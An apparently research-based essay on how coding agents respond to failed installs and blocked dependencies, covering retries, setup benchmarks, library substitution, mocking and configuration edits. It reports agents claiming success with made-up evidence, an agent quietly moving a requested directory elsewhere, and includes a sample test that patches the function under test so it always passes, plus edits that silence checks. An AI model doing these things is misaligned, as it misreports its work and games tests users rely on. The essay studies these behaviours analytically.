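Rerunning a failed job without changing the project's files often works. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs automated jobs called workflows that build, test or publish a project. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.9 million runs of 154,846 workflows in 43,936 public projects over 238 days. It defined a failing streak as one or more failed runs of a workflow between two successful ones. Of 710,654 such streaks, 41.8% ended when the workflow ran again on the same commit and passed.

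Many of these were not deliberate retries, since a workflow on a daily schedule runs again the next day whether or not anyone has noticed the failure. But they still show how often a fault goes away by itself. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues read the logs of 100 streaks and found that a network problem or an outside service had caused 15 of the 50 that ended on an unchanged commit, compared with 7 of the 50 that ended on a new one. Tests also failed intermittently on unchanged code, so the figure covers much more than failed installs.

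Retries become less likely to work as failures accumulate. The next run on the same commit passed in 57.7% of cases after one failure, but in only 3.5% after six or more. This is probably partly because temporary faults clear up early, so the failures that remain are mostly lasting ones. Suppose 60% of failures are temporary and each retry clears a temporary fault 90% of the time. The first retry then works in 54% of cases. Only 13% of the remaining failures are temporary, so the second retry works in about 12% of cases and the third in a little over 1%.

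An agent that wants a working install should retry once or twice and then try something else. Whether to retry also depends on the error. A timeout is a reason to try again, but a message that no version of the package supports this version of Python is not. An agent that retries in both cases is probably working through a fixed list. One that retries only after the timeout is doing better, but it could also have learned in training which fixes usually go with which errors.

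### What setup benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test whether agents can set up the environment for an unfamiliar project. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) uses 994 projects that simple scripts could not fully configure. The best of the three approaches tested, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin ones. Those scores are now old. *HerAgent* reports an increase from 46.3% to 70.4% on 54 projects from another benchmark, SetupBench, for an agent that returns to an earlier saved state when a repair fails.

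| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | 329 Python and 665 Java or Kotlin projects | No missing imports (Python) or successful compilation (Java and Kotlin) |
| SetupBench | 93 tasks | A fixed command confirms the setup |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420 Python projects in *HerAgent*'s evaluation | The environment builds, and the test runner can run or at least find the tests |
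| EnConda-Bench | 4,201 sets of instructions with planted errors | A working setup, plus the right diagnosis and fix |

The first three benchmarks score only the final state, so an agent that finds the cause immediately gets the same score as one that tries ten fixes. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, built EnConda-Bench to assess the intermediate steps. They planted errors in projects' setup instructions, such as a wrong package name or an unsupported Python version, and checked whether agents found each error and proposed a fix that worked. The agents could often locate the errors but had trouble turning the feedback into an effective repair. EnConda-Bench scores the diagnosis and the fix, but not the order in which an agent tries repairs.

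The goal an agent appears to pursue also depends on how success is defined. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) had one language model look for faults in finished setups and another check the faults it reported. When they tested the setup agent from EnvBench this way, 90% of its setups passed the original check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the models tried to use the packages. *DeployBench* (2026) uses an even stricter test, which requires a setup to run a particular experiment from a research paper. An agent trained against a loose check could become very good at producing environments that pass the check but can do little else.

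### What agents do after a fix fails

Establishing the order of events requires reading trajectories. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Failure as a Process*. They used runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Many of these tasks have nothing to do with installing packages. The runs came from seven models, mostly from 2025 and including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three scaffolds. They kept the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. After they dropped 75 runs that had broken down, 1,794 trajectories remained, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

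A language model drafted notes on each run, then two people read the whole run and decided every label. For each failed run, they marked the decisive error (the one that led to the failure) and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs that typically lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16, so agents often built on a mistake for some time before it showed.

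Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error in 30.7% of failed runs was a false assumption about the task or the machine that the agent had not checked. Obstacles in the environment accounted for 8.8%. The researchers also recorded what agents mainly did once a run could no longer be recovered.

| Main behaviour past recovery | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
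|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that can no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs to the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Barandiaran and Rama would count repeating the same failed approach as evidence against an agent having a goal. Agents did this less often than they repaired the wrong problem. In those cases, the agent recognized that something had gone wrong but misidentified the cause, then tried one plausible fix after another. From the outside, this is means-switching. It took up more steps than any other behaviour, and none of those steps brought the task closer to completion.

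In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, usually within about five steps. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and in only 37% of the failed ones before the point of no recovery. An agent's response to errors is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the number of methods it tries, because the response shows whether its next step takes account of what went wrong.

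The comparison has weaknesses. The annotators knew how each run ended, and "past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, even if it could have. Some tasks may produce errors that are easier to interpret. Runs that timed out are missing from the data, and an agent stuck in a loop seems especially likely to time out, so the 15% for repetition may be too low. Success rates for the 21 combinations ranged from 19% to 45%, and newer models may well spend less time on the wrong problem.

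### "sudo: not found"

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a false premise led to a series of workarounds. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared, with a group called "research" and rules about who could use the files. It first tried sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights. This failed with the error "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

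At the second step, the agent tried to create the directory without sudo and, in the same line, to create the group with sudo. It got the same error. The second command was set to run only if the first succeeded, so the directory had almost certainly just been created in the right place. But the agent took the error to mean that it was not allowed to create the directory. It switched to a directory under /tmp, the folder for temporary files, and got the same error about the missing program.

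The agent then said it would work without sudo, but its next command still included it. Over the following steps, it created a third directory inside its home folder and set the group, owner and permissions there. In its final check, it examined this directory and found all the permissions correct. The home folder was /root, which belongs to the administrator account, so the agent very probably had full rights from the start and could have left out sudo at the first step.

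The opening steps of this run were close to the reverse of James's fixed end and varying means. The agent kept using sudo through four commands but twice changed the location of the directory, which was part of what the user had asked for. It later varied its method and applied the correct rules, but by then it was working on the wrong directory.

Moving files to a folder one owns is a common fix for a real lack of permission, so the agent may have misclassified the error and then recalled that fix. It may instead have had a goal all along, such as a shared directory with the right rules, and pursued it under a false belief. The trajectory fits both explanations. Under either one, the changes of method did not serve the user's task, and printing the name of the current account would have exposed the mistake.

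### A list of fixes in a database

Some researchers now give setup agents an explicit memory of fixes. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to condense 781 earlier runs into 667 entries, each with a problem, an explanation and a command. One entry describes a missing shared library that stops Rust programs from building, and gives the command to install it. Errors with different wording often had the same cause and remedy. With this memory, the agent set up 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages.

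The agent in such a system can try one fix after another without inventing any of them, since each command could have come from the database. A reader who saw only the commands might still admire the agent's persistence. A model without a database may have learned much the same list in training. If so, five different fixes in a row are not five separate signs of a goal, because the first makes the others likely.

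Zhou and colleagues built their system's memory from a pool of Python projects and removed every entry that came from the 100 projects they used for testing. The agent set up 82 of the 100 projects without the memory, and 92 when a language model first picked the three most suitable entries from ten candidates. It set up 86 when it received the three closest matches by text similarity, and 81 when the researchers also mixed misleading entries into the memory. These are single runs on 100 projects, so chance could explain a gap of a few points. Still, the memory seems to have been most useful when a language model selected entries to suit the situation.

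The next fix on an agent's list can be wrong for the project. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that had to set up fhempy, a Python extension for home automation. The project used Poetry, an installer that follows a lock file recording the exact version of every package. Poetry reported a conflict, and the agent repeated similar commands before falling back on pip. This bypassed the lock file, packages changed to other versions, and new conflicts followed. The mistake is apparently common enough for the database to include a warning against it, which the system had retrieved 63 times. Using pip is a sensible way to get a package installed, but this project needed the versions in the lock file. An agent pursuing that goal would have tried to resolve the conflict within Poetry.

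## Replacing one library with another

When the reinstall failed, the agent in the invented example rewrote the script to use a different library. Programmers also switch libraries in two different situations, but researchers have mostly counted only one of them.

In a migration, a project replaces a library it already uses with another that does much the same job, and the commit history shows both the removal and the addition. In a substitution, an import fails while the author is still writing the code, and the author immediately uses something else. The author commits only the second library, so the history doesn't show that the first was ever tried.

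The example falls between a migration and a substitution. The script already imported the old package, so a commit made right after the rewrite would have looked like a migration. But the circumstances matched a substitution, and the agent later restored the original import, so its pull request contains no change of library.

### How often projects migrate

*A Study of Library Migration in Java Software* (Teyton, Falleri and colleagues, 2013) examined 8,600 Java projects. It compared the libraries in use at every thirtieth version and listed each pair in which one disappeared and another appeared. One person then removed coincidences by hand, which left 342 migrations (324 in the paper's conclusion). The paper reports that 3.9% of projects had migrated. This figure seems to be the number of migrations divided by the number of projects, which is too high if any project migrated more than once.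 It could also be too low, because checking only every thirtieth version misses libraries that were added and removed in between.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Java Library Migrations* (He, He and colleagues, 2021) relied on commit messages instead. The researchers searched 19,652 Java projects and counted a commit as a migration only if its message clearly described one, as in "Replace org.json with jackson". They found 3,163 such commits, of which 1,459 were moves to a renamed version of the same library. Because most commit messages contain little detail, they also made a generous estimate that included any project that had removed one library from a file and added another to it, if a confirmed migration had involved the same pair.

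C and C++ have no central site for downloading packages, so Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined the dependency files of seven package tools and found 2,191 library migrations.

| Study | Projects | Share that migrated at least once | Stated reasons that cite a faulty library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teyton and colleagues | 8,600 (Java) | About 4% | Only 12 messages gave any reason |
| He and colleagues | 19,652 (Java) | 8.0% to 25.5% | 41 of 420 projects (9.8%) |
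| Gu and colleagues | 19,943 (C and C++) | 6.7% | 8 of 68 commits (11.8%) |

The Java projects in He and colleagues' study had almost 24 million commits in total, with about one confirmed migration per 7,600 commits. But among projects with more commits and more dependencies than the median, between 20% and 57% had migrated at least once. Of the projects that had dropped one of the libraries involved in known migrations, up to 63% may have replaced it with another. This last figure is probably the most relevant, because a developer who has to give up a library is in much the same position as the agent.

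### Why developers migrate

Most of the reasons developers gave for replacing a library had little to do with a blocked import. In the 420 Java projects where He and colleagues found a reason, developers most often wanted a library that fitted better with the rest of the project (30%). Others were replacing a library that was outdated or no longer maintained (18%), or wanted one that was easier to use (18%). Developers on six projects rejected a popular library because its licence required it to be used "for Good, not Evil".

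Bugs and similar faults accounted for 9.8%, but this may understate how often a problem blocked a project from using its original library. The "better fit" category includes libraries that conflicted with another dependency or would not run in the required environment. Even if every project in that category had been blocked, the total would be at most 40%.

One of the 12 messages that Teyton and colleagues found resembles the agent's situation. A developer wanted to publish a project on Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. The developer wrote that this "requires moving from gson which isn't in central (except buggy version)", and moved to org.json, although 15 of the 30 migrations between libraries for the JSON data format in the same data were away from org.json.

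These three studies are therefore a poor source of base rates for the agent's second step. They mostly record planned changes, often made while the old library still worked. The agent switched libraries because an import had just failed, and none of them measures how often people do that.

### Advice that never becomes a commit

A model can learn about replacements from text that no migration study would count. Gu and colleagues quote a forum question from someone who complained that the developers of log4cxx, a C++ logging library, had done nothing for some years, and who wanted to know what else to use. Every answer to such a question names a replacement, whether or not anyone then switches. Since BigCode's corpus includes only forum questions with several answers, a thread like this could well supply several alternatives. Curated lists of libraries also group competing libraries under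 one heading, even if no one has switched between them.

The wording "use X instead" also appears in commit messages. Gu, He and Zhou (2023), in *Self-Admitted Library Migrations in Java, JavaScript, and Python Packaging Ecosystems*, searched commits in 177,378 projects for phrases such as "X instead of Y" and found 33,667 likely migrations, about 85% of them genuine when checked by hand. None of these studies counts forum answers that recommend one library in place of another, so we can't compare their frequency with the rate of one commit in 7,600. There could be very many such answers, and a low rate of migration in commits is not evidence that the advice is rare in training text.

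The advice is probably also fairly uniform, because developers tend to move in the same direction. In He and colleagues' data, 46% of the libraries involved in migrations appeared only as the replacement, and 22% only as the library being replaced. In C and C++, 83% of the replaced libraries had just one replacement in the data, compared with 63% in Python. When nearly everyone who leaves a library moves to the same replacement, a model that has memorised the pair will make the same choice as a developer who carefully compared the options.

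*LibRec* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could name the library that developers had moved to in 2,888 real migrations from Python projects. Showing the models similar migrations from a database improved their results, as did telling them why the developer wanted to change, but the similar migrations helped more on average. That fits with the models relying on recall for much of their success. However, the test favours recall because it counted only the developers' choice as correct, and another library might have served the stated purpose just as well.

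### Which libraries models prefer

Models strongly prefer some libraries over others. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 small Python tasks, with instructions to use an outside library but none named. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across the tasks. The models used pandas, a long-established package for tables of data, in 58% of tasks, and never used Polars, a newer package with similar functions. They also used NumPy, a package for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so some of those uses may have been sensible.

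Twist and colleagues then asked each model to rank the best libraries for five kinds of project, such as a web server, and compared this ranking with the libraries the model used in 100 pieces of starting code for each kind. The two rankings agreed to a statistically significant degree in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some models used the same one or two libraries every time, which left almost nothing to rank.

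The results for programming languages are more telling. For five projects where speed or close control of the machine mattered, the models seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out. Yet Python was the language they used most in 23 of 40 combinations. This looks much more like habit, since a model that wanted the fastest program and acted on its own advice would not have used Python so often.

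All eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may choose differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found a much wider range of libraries in 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Devin. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries. However, they were working in 1,832 existing projects, most of which would already have used libraries. An agent that follows each project's existing choices will use a wide range of libraries, even if it would choose from only a few on its own.

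Only 1.3% of those pull requests added a new dependency to the project's list. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid new packages because they have trouble installing them. If so, some of the other 98.7% could include substitutions, where an agent tried to install a package, failed, and wrote the function with Python's built-in tools. It is just as likely that most tasks were small changes that needed no new package. To find out, researchers would need the agents' trajectories, sorted by whether an install had failed before the library changed.

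### When a switch is a return to the default

Even a trajectory can make an agent's return to its usual library look like a workaround. Suppose an agent starts writing a web server with FastAPI, a fairly new Python package, but the install fails and the agent switches to Flask, an older and better-known one. When Twist and colleagues asked for the starting code of a web server, 88% of the responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, so the agent's first choice was the unusual one. If it forgot the failure and chose again, it would still end up with Flask nearly nine times out of ten.

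The direction of the switch therefore matters a great deal. If Flask and FastAPI were the only options, an agent that takes account of the failure would always switch to the other package, while one that just chooses again would pick each at its usual rate.

| Observed switch | Probability if the agent avoids the blocked package | Probability if it merely chooses again | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
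| FastAPI to Flask | 100% | 88% | 1.1 |
| Flask to FastAPI | 100% | 9% | 11 |

The first switch gives almost no evidence that the agent reacted to the failure, while the second gives quite good evidence. But the rates have to come from the model in question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its responses and Flask in 39%, so its ratio is between two and three for a switch in either direction.

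A high ratio shows only that the failure influenced the choice. If a forum answer recommends FastAPI to people who cannot install Flask, an agent that has learned that answer will make this less common switch even without a goal.

Invented package names can produce the same misleading pattern. Language models sometimes import a package that does not exist, so the install fails. An agent that then switches to a well-known package is correcting its own mistake, not working around an external obstacle.

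### Making the new library fit

Choosing another library is often easier than adapting the code to it. *MigrationMiner* (2019), a tool that finds past migrations in Java code, treats a migration as a replacement that keeps the program's behaviour the same. The new calls have to reproduce what the old ones did, which may take more than remembering the new library's functions.

The sales script makes a small test case. Suppose that the blocked package is pandas and that the file gives the day before the month, so 03/04/2025 means 3 April. The original script might contain these lines:

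```python
import pandas as pd

sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", parse_dates=["date"], dayfirst=True)
totals = sales.groupby(sales["date"].dt.month)["amount"].sum()
```

The agent replaces pandas with Python's built-in `csv` module and dateutil, a small package for reading dates:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
from dateutil.parser import parse

totals = defaultdict(float)
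with open("sales.csv", newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        totals[parse(row["date"]).month] += float(row["amount"])
```

Suppose the file has two sales, 100 on 03/04/2025 and 50 on 25/04/2025. The original gives a total of 150 for April. The replacement gives 100 for March and 50 for April, because dateutil takes the first number as the month unless it is greater than 12. The fault is harder to spot because there is no error message and sales from the 13th onwards are counted in the right month.

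Almost all of the second version is standard code that a model could produce from memory, since reading a file row by row and adding up amounts must occur in countless public scripts. The mistake is leaving out `dayfirst=True`, which records that the dates in this file put the day before the month. The import error doesn't include that fact, and a general forum answer about replacing pandas couldn't, so the agent has to get it from the old code or the data.

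Here dateutil happens to have an option with the same name, so the agent could copy it across. Real migrations can be harder. Han and colleagues describe one between two Python cryptography packages, in code that signs a piece of text. With the old package, the program computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and passes it to a separate signing object. With the new one, the program names the hashing method when it creates the signing object, then passes in the text directly. One of the old steps has no separate counterpart, so replacing each call with its nearest equivalent would not work.

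An agent that gets such a rewrite right has done more than reproduce a stored fix, but this does not show that it had a goal. Commits contain many before-and-after versions of the same code, and a model could learn from them to translate between libraries, much as it learns to translate between languages, without aiming for correct totals.

The agent's response to wrong totals is better evidence of its goals. If it traced them to the dates and added `dayfirst=True` to the call to `parse`, it would be using the result to correct its method, as someone who wanted a working script would. The agent in the invented example faced the same kind of fault but wrote a mock instead.

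## Mocking a dependency instead of using it

The mock in the invented example got the script past the import error but left the totals wrong, so the test still failed. A more careful mock would have made the test pass without making the script work. Programmers also write mocks for good reasons, so whether a mock is a workaround depends on what it replaces and what the test is for.

### Five kinds of stand-in

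Strictly, a mock is one of five kinds of "test double", though programmers often use the word for any stand-in. Zhu, Terragni and colleagues (2025) define all five in *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* and give the example of a program that downloads a file from the web, retrying if the download fails, and saves it in a database. The table extends their example.

| Kind | What it does | In a test of the downloader |
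|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a required place and does nothing | A logger that the program must receive but never calls |
| Stub | Gives fixed answers | A web client that fails the first time and returns a file the second time |
| Fake | Does the real job in a simpler way | A database that keeps its records in a list |
| Spy | Passes calls on to the real object and records them | The real database, plus a record of every save |
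| Mock | Records calls so that the test can check them | A stand-in database, with a check that the program saved the file |

One object can play several of these roles. In the test that Zhu and colleagues describe, the web client fails once and then succeeds, which makes it a stub. The test also checks that the downloader called it exactly twice and used the right address, so it is a mock too. Without these checks, the test would only show that the downloader reported success, which it could do without saving anything.

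### Mocks that help and mocks that hide a fault

A developer may need a mock because a colleague has not finished the real dependency, or because calling it is slow or costs money. Mostafa and Wang (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks in Software Testing*, add that a bug in the dependency could interfere with the test. Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks*, give the example of a function that sells tickets. Their test replaces the payment service with a stand-in that accepts the payment without moving any money, then checks that the function requested exactly one payment.

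That test is about selling tickets, and it doesn't need to find out whether the payment service works. In the sales script, however, the missing package reads the dates and adds up the amounts, which is what the test is supposed to check. Suppose the script keeps this calculation in a function called `monthly_totals`, and the sample file has only April sales, with a correct total of 150. The agent could have written this:

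```python
import sys
from unittest.mock import MagicMock, patch

sys.modules["pandas"] = MagicMock()
import sales

def test_monthly_totals():
    with patch("sales.monthly_totals", return_value={4: 150}):
        assert sales.monthly_totals("sample.csv") == {4: 150}
```

`MagicMock` comes with Python and accepts almost any call, so the script can now import "pandas" without an error. The `patch` line then replaces the function under test with one that returns the expected answer. The test therefore compares the expected answer with itself and would pass even if the real function were broken. If the sales records came from a paid web service, a developer could reasonably mock the download but not the calculation.

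An accurate mock can become misleading if someone changes the real service but not the mock. The test then keeps passing while the program fails in use. To make mocks more realistic, Tiwari and colleagues built a tool that records what happens in a running application and generates mocks from the recordings. Only 154 of its 294 tests fully reproduced the recorded situation.

Mocks can also make a test too easy to pass. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares developers' tests with tests written by the language model DeepSeek and by three coding agents that use it. In one test, the agent's mock supplied a series of ones where the developer had used realistic values. In another, the developer's mock gave an answer that depended on the input, while the agent's mock always returned true. Faulty checks on mocks accounted for 67% of the agents' failures in Java and 82% in Python, and often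 the agent had left the check out. But the agents sometimes used a real object where the developer had used a mock, which the comparison counts as an error even though it may make the test better.

### How often developers mock

Mostafa and Wang searched 5,000 GitHub projects for four mocking frameworks (packages that help programmers write mocks) and found them in about 23% of the projects that had tests. Only 2,046 of the projects had tests, according to a preprint by Xiao, Li and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks in Apache*. The 459 projects with a mocking framework were about 9% of the full 5,000.

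*An empirical study on the usage of mocking frameworks in Apache* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of that preprint, reports a much higher share for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many large open-source programs. The study started with 246 Java projects and excluded 53 that had no linked repository, had no tests or would not compile. Of the remaining 193 projects, 127 (66%) used a mocking framework. Size probably explains much of the difference from GitHub, since 88% of the large Apache projects used a framework, compared with 34% of the small ones.

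The 23% and the 66% are the shares of projects that used a mocking framework at least once. They exclude mocks that developers wrote by hand, so the share of projects with any mocks is probably higher. Mocks are much rarer within projects. Xiao and colleagues found that in 70% of the Apache projects, fewer than a tenth of the test files used a mocking framework.

*To mock or not to mock*, a study of more than 2,000 test dependencies in four systems, reports that whether developers mocked a dependency depended heavily on what it did in the program. In the Apache projects, the outside classes that developers mocked most often were those for web server requests and responses. Tiwari and colleagues cite a finding that developers are most likely to introduce mocks when they first write a test class. This suggests that most human mocking is planned, and that people less often add a mock later because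 something has blocked them. None of these studies measures how often blocked developers respond with a mock, so they don't provide the base rate needed for comparison with the agent.

A model that learned from Stack Overflow threads about mocking would see many ways to write a mock and much less discussion of whether to write one. For *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking*, Ahmed, Opu and colleagues (2025) collected 25,302 questions about mocking posted on the site between August 2008 and August 2024. More than 70% were about how to do something, such as mock a file or a web service, and questions about concepts were rare.

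Not all of these questions reach a training corpus. They had 35,374 answers in total, so fewer than half of the questions can have had the three answers that BigCode required for its corpus. Other corpora may keep more.

### Mocks in agents' commits

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) compared mocks in commits by agents with mocks in other commits. From 114,098 active GitHub repositories, they selected 2,168 that mainly used Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. These repositories had 1,254,878 commits in 2025, and 48,563 of them named a coding agent as author or co-author. They checked 500 of these agent commits by hand and found that all were correctly identified.

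The researchers called a commit a test commit if it added or changed a test file, identified by its name or folder. To find mocks, they searched the names of functions, variables and other parts of the code for "dummy", "stub", "spy", "mock" or "fake", along with a few terms specific to Python. A commit counted as adding a mock only if it introduced a new name of this kind. In a sample of 100 commits that the search picked out, 94 did add a mock.

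These checks show how often the method gave false positives, but not how much it missed. If a user had turned off the line that names the agent, the method counted the commit as human work. If agents do mock more, such mistakes would make the gap between agents and humans look smaller than it is.

| Comparison | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| All commits that add mocks to tests | 8% | 3% |
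| Median share of test commits that add mocks, in 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| Median share of test commits that add mocks, in 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |

The 36% is a share of agents' test commits (3,934 of 11,035), according to the body of the paper, although the abstract gives it as a share of all their commits. The second row shows the much lower shares of all commits. The relative gap between agents and others is wider there, partly because agents change tests more often.

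The last two rows compare agents with others in the same repositories, which is fairer because some projects need many more mocks than others. Hora and Robbes call the difference negligible in the repositories with fewer agent commits and report a small effect in those with more. Agents therefore seem to mock somewhat more than people do on the same projects, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

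The gap between 36% and 26% could partly reflect differences in the work. A large commit has more chances to include a mock than a small one, and the comparison does not adjust for size. Agents may also spend more of their time writing new tests, which is when people tend to add mocks.

Project instructions also affect whether agents use mocks. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, tells agents to mock outside services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits to the project added mocks. The project browser-use forbids mocking anything except language models. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits with mocks there, two of which appeared to break the rule.

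Among the 496 repositories where agents had added at least one stand-in, 95% had names containing "mock" in agents' commits, compared with 91% for others' commits. For "fake", the shares were 32% for agents and 57% for others, and for "spy", they were 33% and 51%. These are shares of repositories, not of stand-ins.

The smaller variety of test doubles in agents' commits may be weak evidence of their habits. In the repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median was one mock commit by agents and 12 by others. If 5% of mock commits included a fake, whoever wrote them, one commit would have a 5% chance of including a fake, and 12 commits would have a 46% chance of including at least one. The method also classifies test doubles by name, so it would count a function called `mockFetch` as a mock even if it only returned a fixed answer, which would make it a stub. Agents may prefer the word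 "mock" more than mocks in the strict sense.

### Habit, sandbox or reward

If agents do mock more than people, the frequency of mocks in public code cannot fully explain how often agents write them. The excess could come from the way a model imitates people, from the environments agents work in, or from training that rewards passing tests. Hora and Robbes did not test any of these explanations.

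A model that learned to mock only from people can still mock more often than they do if it favours the most common response to each situation. Suppose people mock in 70% of tests that involve an outside service and in 4% of other tests. If a third of tests involve such a service, people mock in 26% of tests overall. A model that always made the most common choice would mock in every test that involves an outside service and in no others, or 33% of tests.

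Some evidence suggests that models have a learned tendency to mock. Hora and Robbes cite an earlier study of one software system, Apache Dubbo, in which GPT-4o tended to produce more mocks than the developers had. They also quote the programmer Kent Beck, who complained that a model may choose a mock "even though the actual object is fine". An unavailable service would not explain that choice. But this evidence is limited to one system and an anecdote, and the agents in *Executable but Unfaithful* sometimes mocked less than the developers.

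Agents may also mock a dependency because they cannot reach the real one. Companies often run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that may have no network connection, database or passwords. A developer on the same project may have all three. Comparing commits within a repository does not remove this difference, because the developer and the agent may still work on different machines.

Blocked agents could produce the whole gap without being very common. Suppose an agent mocks in 26% of its test commits when nothing blocks it, the same rate as others, and in 95% when it cannot reach a dependency. The 95% is a rough guess from Matter's first runs, in which agents almost always wrote stand-ins for a missing package. If the agent were blocked in about one in seven test commits, its overall mocking rate would be 36%.

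One comparison counts slightly against this explanation. Copilot's coding agent normally works in a temporary sandbox on GitHub's servers, while Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer. If sandboxes were the main cause, Copilot should mock noticeably more, but its share was only slightly higher, at 36% to Claude's 34%. But the two agents have different users and projects, and some commits with Copilot's name may have come from its other products.

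Reinforcement learning could also make mocks more common, but only if they improve the score. Many bug-fixing tasks are scored with the project's own tests, which the agent cannot change, so a mock in a test that the agent wrote for itself would not directly raise the score. A mock could raise it if the scoring program ran the agent's tests, or if the agent could put a replacement package where the project's tests would import it. The agents' missing checks fit this explanation, because leaving out a check removes one way for a test to fail. They also fit the explanation that agents imitate human developers, who checked only 9% of the calls to their mocks in the 11 Java projects that Zhu and colleagues studied.

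Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative. If its share of mocks rose only when its own tests affected the score, reward would be the likely cause. If the share was already high before reinforcement learning, the tendency must have come from earlier training.

### What happened before the mock

A commit doesn't record whether anything blocked the agent. Three agents could submit the same mock of a database, one because the user asked for it, another because it planned the test that way, and a third because it had tried the real database and failed to connect. Only the third agent changed its method after hitting an obstacle. Commits also leave out temporary mocks, like the one the agent in the invented example wrote and then removed.

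Trajectories would show the failed connection, the agent's next command, any reason it gave, and whether it looked for another way to reach the database, such as starting a local copy. With enough trajectories, researchers could compare how often agents mock a dependency after being blocked from using it with how often they do so without being blocked. If the two rates were about equal, the block would explain little of the mocking, even if the change of method looked purposeful.

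Matter's experiments supply the first of these rates. A file in the repository explained where the missing package normally came from. The tests could pass only if the agent made a replacement for the package or changed the tests, so any agent that passed had done one or the other. The agents therefore responded to a block. But the package was never available in these repositories, so we can't tell from these runs how often the same agents would have mocked it if it had been available.

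## Editing configuration to get past a failing check

After removing the mock, the agent in the invented example changed the settings of its test runner. In pytest, a common test runner for Python, that edit could be one line in a settings file:

```
addopts = "--continue-on-collection-errors"
```

pytest normally stops before running any tests if it cannot import one of the test files. With this option it runs the tests in the other files, but still counts the failed import as an error. A developer with forty test files, one of them broken, would have good reason to use it. The agent had a single test, in the file that failed, so the option could not have helped. An agent that knew what the option does would have had no reason to choose it, which makes a recalled fix the likelier explanation.

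The agent's earlier workarounds changed the environment, the script and what the test ran against. Editing configuration can leave all of these alone and change only what counts as a failure.

### Three kinds of edit

A linter searches code for likely mistakes and poor style without running it. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. Either can block a change, as can an installer that rejects a set of package versions or a CI job that fails. An agent can often get past any of these checks by editing one line of configuration.

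| Edit | Example | When it is the correct repair | When it hides a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence a linter or type checker | `totals = monthly_totals(path)  # type: ignore` | A package came with wrong type information | `path` is sometimes empty, and the script will crash |
| Loosen a build or dependency setting | `pandas>=1.3.5` in place of `pandas==1.3.5` | The author simply wrote down the version installed that day | Later versions read the dates differently |
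| Let a CI job fail without failing the build | `continue-on-error: true` | The job tries out a version of Python that the project does not support yet | The job tests the version that most users have |

The same configuration edit can repair something or hide a fault, and a reviewer who looks only at the changed line may not know enough about the project to tell which.

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives a real example of a warning that a developer should silence. The linter SonarQube reported that a Java class never used one of its private fields, and SonarQube's documentation advised deleting such fields. But Lombok, an outside package, generated code that filled the field, so deleting it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube makes an exception for this case.

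### How often developers silence warnings

Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied 1,425 open-source Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, tools that search for several hundred kinds of likely bug. Developers can silence these tools with a separate filter file or with an annotation, a short marker in the code itself. Filter files silenced particular warnings in 168 projects (12%), and annotations did so in 91 (6%). Since 20 projects had both, about one project in six used at least one of them. (The paper prints 13% and 7%, slightly more than its own counts give.)

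To find out why, two of the researchers read a sample of 368 filter entries and 340 annotations, along with the code each one applied to.

| Reason for the suppression | Filter files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had misidentified the problem | 5% | 4% |
| The warning fitted the rule, but the code needed no change | 68% | 61% |
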